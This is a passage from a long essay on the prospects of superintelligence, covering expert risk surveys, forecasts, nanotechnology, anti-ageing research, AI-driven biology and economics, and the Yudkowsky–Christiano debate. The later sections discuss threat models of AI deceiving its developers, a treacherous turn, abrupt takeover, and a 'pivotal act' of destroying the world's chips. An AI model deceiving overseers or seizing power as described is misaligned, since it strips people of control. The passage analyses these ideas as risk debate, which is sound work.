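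Answers also depend on how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked one random group for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They asked another for the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet the median answer was 10% for the second and 5% for the first. Respondents may have found the disaster easier to imagine once the question gave a cause. They may also have had no settled probability in mind before they were asked.

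Grace and colleagues cite a more alarming result from Ezra Karger and colleagues, who in 2023 asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. The graduates' estimates were nearly a million times lower when they saw the odds of other rare events before answering. In her *FAQ*, Grace doubts that AI researchers make the same mistake, because someone who means one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. Her argument seems right for the median, but Karger's result is still a reason not to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful.

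### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part in the survey. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

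He found two clusters of opinion. People in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible.

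Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, although Omohundro and Bostrom had made it central to the argument that AI is dangerous. Those who knew it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The worry could also come first, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

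Field's reading experiment gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity is the main cause. He gave each participant one of four passages, including an extract from Joy's article in Wired, and their opinions hardly changed, though a short passage is a weak test. One participant objected to a reading because it reminded them of how Kurzweil extrapolates from Moore's law, which is another complaint about forecasting rather than about the benefits.

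Field also asked when people should build AGI, and most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". This answer fits Urban's pattern better than any probability estimate, since it implies that AGI is worth having and that the timing matters. But safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and the academics and engineers showed little agreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on short-term questions), put it at 0.12%.

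### How well the forecasts have held up

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, thirteen years earlier than respondents in 2022 did. When Grace's team asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the answer was 2116. In the journal version of the paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add a third method. They asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they joined it, and extended that rate into the future. This gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for tasks and 93 for occupations. The dates are unreliable because a change in the question's wording can move them by about seventy years.

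Forecasts for mathematics seem to have moved earlier too. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take about 22 years to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, and 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million award. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The panel therefore expected faster progress, although its question also counted substantial help.

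Even so, the panel seems to have underestimated progress in software. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

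These experts still put AGI at around 2050. Their definition is demanding, since the system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. They were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its arrival. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with a similar question. It had asked panel members to predict how the panel would eventually judge the pace of progress, but presented their answers as the probabilities of different scenarios. It corrected the report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

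Forecasts that put AI progress too late weaken one reason for ignoring its danger, the belief that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. In Field's survey, 42% agreed with that belief. Late forecasts don't show that the same people are wrong about danger, but the errors may have affected their risk estimates. In 2023, researchers who gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome mostly imagined that people would have decades to prepare.

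The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Both optimists and pessimists explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But AI in 2030 is also much more powerful in the rapid scenario, so the difference isn't due to speed alone.

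A month earlier, 57.5% of the panel's experts had predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. As in 2023, experts expected good results overall but also took the possibility of disaster seriously. The institute planned to ask about AI's benefits in its next round. To test the claim that superintelligence's benefits are possible, it would need to ask what AI could achieve after a safe transition.

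## 1986 to 2026: Whether the benefits are physically possible, and how soon they could come

Nobody has run that survey, so the evidence for the possibility claim has to come from chemistry, biology and economics. Some critics in these fields say a promised benefit is impossible. Many more say it would take far longer than its promoters expect, which would not refute the possibility claim.

### Building with molecules

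Drexler proposed one of the most ambitious of these technologies in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined tiny machines called assemblers, which would build objects by holding reactive molecules in the right position until they bonded. They could make almost any product cheaply, and related machines could enter the body and repair its cells. Kurzweil's nanobots come from this idea. In a more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler calculated, among other things, how stiff a molecular arm must be to hit its target despite vibrations from heat.

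One assembler would be too slow to be useful on its own. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, and a machine that placed a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to place them all. Making useful quantities would require enormous numbers of assemblers, so Drexler originally expected them to build copies of themselves, which led to the fear of runaway nanobots.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. He wrote, in a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, that placing every atom "would require magic fingers". His two objections became known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around it, so an assembler would need many fingers to control them. But the fingers are also made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit in a space about a millionth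 of a millimetre across. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers, so the machine couldn't release them where it needed to.

Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, "neither have nor need" such fingers. (Ribosomes build proteins in cells by following genetic instructions.) His machines would position whole reactive molecules, which would then react through ordinary chemistry.

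The two men continued the argument that December in the chemists' magazine C&EN. Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, and Foresight, which Drexler helped found, presented this as a retreat. But Smalley raised the new objection that enzymes work in water, so a factory based on them could not make steel or computer chips. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither water nor enzymes, and would press molecules together mechanically. Smalley did not believe pressing would give enough control over the reaction.

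Smalley also worried that talk of dangerous nanobots, including Joy's article in Wired, would turn the public against nanotechnology. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, complained that Smalley's position denied "both the promise and the peril". Davis later argued similarly about superintelligence.

The New Atlantis (2004) concluded that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology, but a lack of successful criticism is only weak evidence that a design would work. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, gave a more useful assessment in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It found that calculations could not reliably predict how fast Drexler's proposed factories would run, how many errors they would make or how complex their products could be. According to the Foresight Institute's *National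 Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the council described the theoretical work as "visionary engineering analysis" and called for experiments to test it.

Ribosomes are molecular machines that build complicated products from instructions, so no law of nature forbids machines of that general kind. It is still unknown whether the same approach can work without water and make diamond or steel, and nobody has yet built an assembler.

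Even if Drexler's programme failed completely, most of the medical benefits could still be possible, because drugs, gene therapies and transplanted cells use molecular machinery the body already has. The failure would do more to weaken the case for Kurzweil's table-top factories and for his hope that people will merge with AI through nanobots in their brains.

### Repairing an ageing body

Urban compared the body to a car that could run forever if its owner kept replacing the worn parts. In the early 2000s, the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who had trained as a computer scientist, built a research programme on the same idea, called Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). He argued that doctors don't need to understand everything that causes ageing, because they can periodically repair the damage it does.

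De Grey counted seven kinds of damage. Some cells die without being replaced, some multiply as cancers, and others stop working properly but do not die. Mutations build up in the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Waste collects inside cells and between them, and the proteins that hold tissue together become stiff. He proposed a repair for each, such as using enzymes from soil bacteria to digest the waste inside cells. The most drastic, for cancer, was to delete the genes for indefinite cell division from as much of the body as possible, then supply fresh stem cells about once a decade to keep the patient alive.

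The first treatments would not have to be perfect. Suppose a treatment at age 60 repairs enough damage that the patient doesn't return to the same condition until 80. Researchers then have twenty years to develop a better treatment, which might last until the patient is 110. De Grey called the point at which treatments improve faster than people age "escape velocity". Kurzweil's claim about regaining a year of life expectancy every year is the same idea.

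In 2005, 28 researchers on ageing published a rebuttal to de Grey in *EMBO Reports*. They wrote that none of his proposed therapies had been shown to extend the life of any organism, and that each would need decades of work even if it proved useful. They also objected to presenting such a plan to the public as though it were nearly ready. Their arguments about timing and evidence were strong, but they did not identify any law of nature that repair would break.

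The magazine *Technology Review* then offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was too wrong to deserve learned debate. This was a very hard task, because showing that SENS was mistaken would not be enough. In 2006 the judges decided that nobody had succeeded, though they gave half the money to the best entry, by Preston Estep and eight colleagues, who had called SENS pseudoscience. One judge, the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold, said he would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were right, but that Estep's team had not proved them false.

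Curing diseases one by one would not achieve what de Grey wants. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so a medicine that halved the risk at every age would add only about eight years. To add 75 years this way, doctors would have to cut the risk by a factor of more than 600. Adding that many years almost certainly requires slowing ageing itself or repairing the damage.

Human trials are still a long way from testing this. Drugs that kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but don't die, have extended the lives of mice, but one from Unity Biotechnology did no better than a placebo against knee arthritis in 2020. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Life Biosciences to begin a small trial of partial reprogramming, which uses three genes to make old cells more youthful. The trial mainly tests whether the treatment is safe in patients with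 damaged optic nerves, and even complete success would show only that doctors can rejuvenate one tissue in the eye.

### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could greatly shorten this work. He gave his reasons in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which has the same title as the book chapter about Kurzweil. Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks at a time. Its owners could run millions of copies, each thinking ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

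Amodei rejects both the idea that such a country would transform the world within days and the idea that it would make little difference. He starts from the economic concept of marginal return, which is how much an extra unit of an input adds to output. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains almost nothing by hiring more pilots. He asks how much extra intelligence would add to a task, and lists five things that would limit progress once intelligence was plentiful.

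| Limit | Example | What intelligence could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the physical world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Invent laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments |
| Missing data | Physicists have too few accelerator results to choose between theories | Build a better accelerator sooner |
| Complexity | Chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow quickly | Very little |
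| Human constraints | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits | Improve how trials work, within ethical limits |
| Laws of physics | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei, who used to work in biology, still thinks the returns to intelligence there are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually of a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. One example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it as a general tool. He also points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries, he adds, don't depend on one another.

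From this he guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

The factor of ten is the weakest part of the argument. A scientist who makes several discoveries may also have better equipment, funding and students than others. Biologists needed years of DNA sequencing to work out what CRISPR did in bacteria, though it looks like an obvious opportunity in hindsight. Amodei presents the figure as a guess, and his examples support the claim of a speedup better than the claim that it would be tenfold.

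His list of results includes preventing Alzheimer's disease, defeating nearly all infectious diseases and reducing cancer by 95%. He notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year, so human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. But at that rate, deaths would fall by 87% in a century, and the 95% reduction he forecasts would take nearly 150 years.

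Amodei also suggests that lifespans could double to 150. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, though he acknowledges that this came mostly from preventing early deaths rather than slowing ageing. He adds that some drugs increase rats' maximum lifespan by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that an animal can live that long, but not that doctors could alter an adult human to do so.

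Amodei also notes that nobody could confirm a lifespan of 150 within ten years. Researchers would need a reliable biological measure of ageing, one that a drug could improve only if it also made people live longer. Even if cures arrive as fast as he expects, he thinks uploading minds will take more than ten years.

### One slow step

Amodei argues that better drugs would reduce the delays of clinical testing because they need smaller trials. Many trials are large because the drug barely works. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug ten times as effective needs about a hundredth as many. Covid vaccines took nine months to reach approval, and he thinks two would have been enough.

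This helps less with safety. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 patients, however well the drug works. They also can't discover a side effect that takes five years to appear any sooner than that, unless some earlier sign reveals it.

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, five for discovery and seven for testing in people. An AI that made discovery a hundred times faster would finish that part in about eighteen days. The drug would still take just over seven years, so the process would be only 1.7 times as fast. If testing were also cut to one year, the process would be about eleven times as fast as the original twelve years.

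Running a thousand such projects at once would produce many more drugs, but the first would arrive no sooner. Suppose a treatment for ageing takes four attempts, each based on what went wrong in the last trial. Testing would take 28 years with seven-year trials and four years with one-year trials. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on short trials and few repetitions. He assumes that a drug that works very well would take about a year from start to finish, and that "a few tries" would be enough.

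### Weak links in the economy

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because of a rubber seal, although its other parts were far more sophisticated. In the same way, tasks that nobody can speed up will hold back an economy that does everything else well. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports his point that people have about 100 million times as much computing power on their desks as the best computers of the early 1970s had, but are not 100 million times as productive.

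Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks make up a share *s* of the economy, total output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. At 0, it can't make up for any of the shortfall, so the scarcest task limits total output. At 1 or above, doing even one task infinitely well would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The table gives the factor by which output would grow.

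| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At their preferred value, unlimited thinking would make the economy only 19% larger. The figure is low partly because the calculation holds the output of every other task fixed. In practice, people who lost office jobs could help with tasks AI could not do, such as building hospitals or caring for patients. The result also depends heavily on σ, and nobody knows how it would change if AI made it much easier to reorganise production.

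Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, letting automation produce new ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues past trends, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would otherwise have been. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. An infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but it shows how much income depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly firms had automated tasks in the past by asking ChatGPT, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

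Their critics mostly accept the logic but dispute the speed. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come sooner, and therefore growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes the disagreement mainly to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

None of these models rules out cures, and economic output is a poor measure of health. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease might add little to GDP and could even reduce spending on care. Conversable Economist suggests that health gains could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. The weak-links argument still applies to medical research, because slow trials can delay a treatment even if it was discovered quickly.

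In slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says he believes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His essay of the same name argues that weak links slow the benefits but may speed up the harm, because damaging one link can be enough to break the chain. Curing a disease requires discovery, testing, manufacturing and delivery all to work, while an attacker who uses AI to break into a virology laboratory needs only one weak point. If this is right, the dangers of a powerful AI could arrive years before most of its benefits.

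### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delays for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a new species. By "normal" they mean that AI can transform society, as both of those technologies did, but only after people develop useful products from it, adopt them and reorganise their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs inside them.

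This is mainly a claim about speed, so someone could accept it and still believe the benefits are possible. But it weakens Urban's picture of a single dangerous passage to superintelligence, since slow progress leaves time to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

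Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework at a machine-learning conference in July. He said it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). That is a large exception, because Good's intelligence explosion is this process. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks AI will probably help create more powerful AI, but that limits other than intelligence will restrain its effect on the world.

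### Proofs and patients in 2026

AI's 2026 results in mathematics are strong evidence that extra intelligence can solve very hard problems. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In 2023 the typical AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind around 2050. Alpöge said he guided the search himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

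The proof is about 17 million lines of code, written so that a program called Lean can check every step. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's "full confidence" that it is correct. On 3 December, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported two proofs of another longstanding conjecture, that the classes of algebraic problem known as VP and VNP are different.

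Mathematics has almost none of the limits on Amodei's list. A mathematician needs no laboratory, patients or permission from a regulator, and a computer can check an enormous proof quickly. Physics also needs experiments. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the Riemann proof alongside a "candidate" theory of quantum gravity and a "proposed" new definition of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. This caution is appropriate because a theory of gravity can be mathematically flawless and still be false, and choosing between such theories may require measurements that no existing instrument can make.

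Medicine is slower still. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The company had found the drug with the help of AI. Phase 3 is usually the last stage of testing before approval, which the trial's lead investigator expects to take another three to four years if all goes well.

Insilico took about eighteen months to identify a target in the body and choose a molecule to act on it. It began testing the drug in people in late 2021, so approval in 2029 or 2030 would mean about eight years of human testing. That timeline is close to the one for the imaginary drug with a fast discovery and seven years of trials. But one drug can't refute Amodei's forecast, because Insilico discovered it with much weaker AI than he describes, and he expects the fastest approvals to go to treatments with dramatic effects.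 A better test would be whether an AI-designed drug that plainly cures a serious disease can get from its first patient to approval in about a year.

So far, the evidence that most diseases could be cured is much stronger than the evidence for Kurzweil's schedule. No known law of nature makes cancer or Alzheimer's disease incurable. Much longer lives are plausible but unproven, and the most ambitious forms of nanotechnology are more doubtful. A superintelligence might find solutions that no one has thought of, but it would still have to test them in the physical world.

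### Living in a solved world

*Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that the transition has gone well and asks what people would do afterwards. In what Bostrom calls a solved world, machines do every job better than people, and many leisure activities also lose their practical point. Someone who jogs to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and a machine might bring up their children with more patience and skill. Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could enjoy intense pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, set themselves artificial goals as players do in games, and keep traditions or promises that a machine can't keep for them. Some of this may sound empty to people who want the world to need them. Amodei is less troubled by the loss of purpose, since he already enjoys cycling up mountains without caring that someone else is faster. He finds it harder to say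 how people would earn a living, and suspects it will involve an economic system that nobody has yet imagined well.

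## 2022 to 2026: How hard the transition looks, in argument and experiment

Bostrom assumes a successful transition when he describes a solved world. People who share his hopes disagree widely about how likely that transition is, and since 2022 AI systems have been capable enough for them to test some of their arguments experimentally.

### Yudkowsky's list and Christiano's reply

In June 2022, Yudkowsky listed more than forty reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website. He sets a low bar for success and would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He says that if anyone at all survives, the builders have solved alignment.

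He thinks the problem is solvable in principle. If researchers had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that really work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, he argues, they will have to rely on today's fragile methods, and they won't get another try after their first serious mistake with a sufficiently dangerous system.

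Paul Christiano replied the same month. He ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and had helped develop the method of training AI systems on human ratings of their answers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that governments might respond uselessly even if everyone saw the danger. In April 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it is close to certain.

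Much of this gap comes from what each expects researchers to learn before the critical attempt. Christiano accepts that there will be only one such attempt, but says Yudkowsky often takes this to mean that earlier experiments can't teach anyone much. Researchers can build small versions of alignment failures and see which remedies work. Christiano worries that nothing will force developers to do this work, since they can sell useful AI without it. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not for science.

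Yudkowsky argues that experiments will miss many problems. He expects AIs to deceive people, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, and guesses that this problem is about average in how early it appears, so roughly half of the others would appear only after AIs had started to deceive. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they will be able to study the remaining problems, and if they can't, the later problems hardly matter. This is a good answer if a solution that works in weak systems also works in strong ones, which Yudkowsky doubts.

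Both men use analogies from biology. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky concludes that training a system hard towards a goal doesn't give it that goal. He also expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does, because false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which training can correct, while a system with a bad goal can still do well in training. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison, because breeders choose what to select for. If people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expects it would have worked across the present range of human behaviour and broken down only at a level far beyond it. Superintelligence is by definition far beyond that range, so his analogy is more reassuring about the systems that come before superintelligence.

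Christiano thinks those early systems could do much of the remaining work. He expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment research. He also expects people to be able to use the results, because checking an idea is usually much easier than having it. Yudkowsky replies that people can't check a plan whose consequences they can't foresee. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct air conditioner design and still not understand why the air came out cold. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports Christiano's view, since a computer could check every step of an argument that people cannot read. But that proof started from an exact statement of what had to be proved, which nobody has for AI safety.

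They also disagree about what an aligned AI would be for. Yudkowsky expects other developers to catch up within months or a few years, so he thinks the first group with an aligned AI must use it for a "pivotal" act that stops everyone else. His deliberately exaggerated example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that run AI. Christiano calls this idea misguided. He argues that aligned AIs could lower the risk in several smaller ways, such as advancing safety research and demonstrating the danger convincingly, and that existing states would see any company that sought enough power for a pivotal act as a mortal threat.

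The table gives some of their other disagreements.

| Subject | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a model's internal workings | Researchers have no idea what goes on inside, and finding out would not make a strong system safe | Hard, but Yudkowsky is too pessimistic and doesn't know the field well |
| Getting an AI to accept correction | Conflicts with the reasoning that makes an AI capable, and MIRI failed to find a way | MIRI's failure is weak evidence, because few people have tried |
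| Training an AI to imitate human thought | Probably impossible for a powerful system, since words capture only the surface of thought | Roughly an even chance that it could compete with other methods |
| Using AIs to check each other | Superintelligences would cooperate with each other and not with people | Developers can train AIs to find flaws in each other's proposals |
| How an AI thinks | In a completely alien way | Unclear, since it may learn much of its thinking by predicting people |

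Yudkowsky's pessimism comes partly from the number of things that have to go right. If there are twelve problems and each solution has a 95% chance of still working in a superintelligence, the chance that all twelve work is 54%. At 80% each, it is 7%. Christiano points out that reasons for hope can add up too. If five approaches each have a 20% chance of solving the whole problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. Both calculations assume that the chances are independent, and they may well not be. For example, every approach that relies on people checking an AI's work would fail if the AI could fool them.

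Christiano's reply shows that someone can accept most of Yudkowsky's premises and still find his certainty unjustified. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's list, because Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument.

### A book, a treaty and two responses

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They begin by describing modern AI as grown rather than designed. Engineers write the training program, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine how the AI behaves, and nobody knows what most of those numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the resulting AI will have preferences only loosely connected to what it was rewarded for, just as people evolved to seek energy-rich food but now enjoy calorie-free sweeteners.

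The rest of the argument is that intelligence can serve almost any goal and that gathering resources helps with almost any goal, so a superintelligence with strange preferences would use the Earth for something other than keeping people alive. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that such machines would rearrange the world for "their own weird purposes, and we die as a side effect". The "it" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* means a superintelligence built with anything like current methods. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets the same condition and calls human extinction "the expected outcome".

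They propose an international treaty to stop the work. Countries would put advanced AI chips under international monitoring, and nobody could run more than a small number outside it. The book suggests a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, which would let people do more with fewer chips. Countries would have to be willing to use force to uphold the treaty, including by bombing a data centre that violated it.

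Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an agreement among the powerful would only delay disaster unless progress in both hardware and software halted worldwide. The treaty is an attempt at such a halt. It would be easier to verify than the bans that Joy's critics dismissed, because training a leading model takes large numbers of specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Inspectors could monitor training by counting these chips, at least until researchers learned to train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

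Neither author wants the halt to last forever. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems, and that it wanted humanity to build them once people knew how to do so safely. The most famous advocates of a ban are therefore also among the clearest supporters of the view Urban described. The book suggests using the halt to make people more intelligent, so that they have a better chance of solving alignment, an idea close to Vinge's intelligence amplification.

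Clara Collier takes the danger seriously but found the book unconvincing. In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review in the magazine *Asterisk*, she argues that its case depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which the authors used to defend at length and now barely discuss. If AI improves gradually, developers will have many systems of intermediate strength to learn from, and other AIs to help them. *AGI Ruin* partly answers this by arguing that however slowly AI improves, there will be a first time when an AI could defeat its creators, and no earlier test can fully reproduce that situation. But gradual progress would make the step to that point smaller, and a method that had worked for ten small steps would be more likely to work for the eleventh. Collier is right that the argument for near-certain extinction needs more than the fact that such a step exists.

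Goertzel, once head of research at MIRI's predecessor, answered more harshly. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (Goertzel), he accepts that nobody can rule out extinction, but says Yudkowsky and Soares leap from "might" to "almost certainly". He agrees that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but says nobody is going to build one that way. He says people will start with something like human values and give the machine the job of serving at least some humans.

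He also thinks intelligence and compassion tend to develop together. Mammals are more intelligent and more caring than reptiles, and humans can empathise with more kinds of creature than other mammals can. This is weak evidence, because mammals raise their young and many live in groups, which could explain their compassion instead, and because humans also use their intelligence to run slaughterhouses. His better evidence is that training already changes how language models behave, which suggests that developers can teach values to some extent.

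Goertzel wants thousands or millions of people to develop AGI together in the open, and he runs a company building a platform for this. He thinks AGI built this way would be less likely to end up with one narrow, destructive goal. He also warns that fear of AGI could push its development underground or hand control of it to a small elite. Openness would protect people from a tyrant, but it wouldn't solve Yudkowsky's problem, because if one badly aligned superintelligence is enough to cause a catastrophe, more builders mean more chances to make one.

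### What alignment would leave unsolved

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, criticises an "all or nothing" view that many optimists and pessimists share. On this view, people either fail at alignment and lose everything, or succeed and have the AI solve all their other problems. Like Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to fit about a century of progress into a few years. This could bring much longer healthy lives and a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy, but it would also force people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse, one after another.

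To show why speed matters, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) asks readers to imagine the last century's developments squeezed into a decade, with people still thinking and governing at their normal pace. The Cuban missile crisis, which took thirteen days, would have lasted about 31 hours.

They call the hard decisions "grand challenges", which include takeover by people as well as by AI. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials willing to obey, but an army and civil service of AIs would have no one to refuse an order. Aligning AIs only to do what their owner wants would increase this danger. Other challenges include new weapons, which could include engineered diseases and swarms of drones, and the possibility that a group in power permanently locks in its values, even if everyone later comes to see them as mistaken. People would also have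 to decide what rights digital minds have and who owns the resources of space.

An aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, so MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which ones can wait for it. A problem can't wait if it arrives before the superintelligence does, or if the chance to deal with it will be gone by then. The table applies their test to five of the challenges.

| Challenge | Could people leave it to an aligned superintelligence? |
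|---|---|
| Engineered diseases | Only partly, because weaker AI could help someone make one first |
| Seizure of power by a small group | No, because the group might control the superintelligence |
| Lasting bad values | Only if nobody locks them in beforehand |
| Rights of digital minds | Partly, but early laws and habits may be hard to undo |
| Ownership of space | Mostly, unless someone claims it first |

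Agreements to share power are easiest to reach early, while no country or company knows who will be ahead. Some preparations, such as new laws and institutions, also take years no matter how good the advice is.

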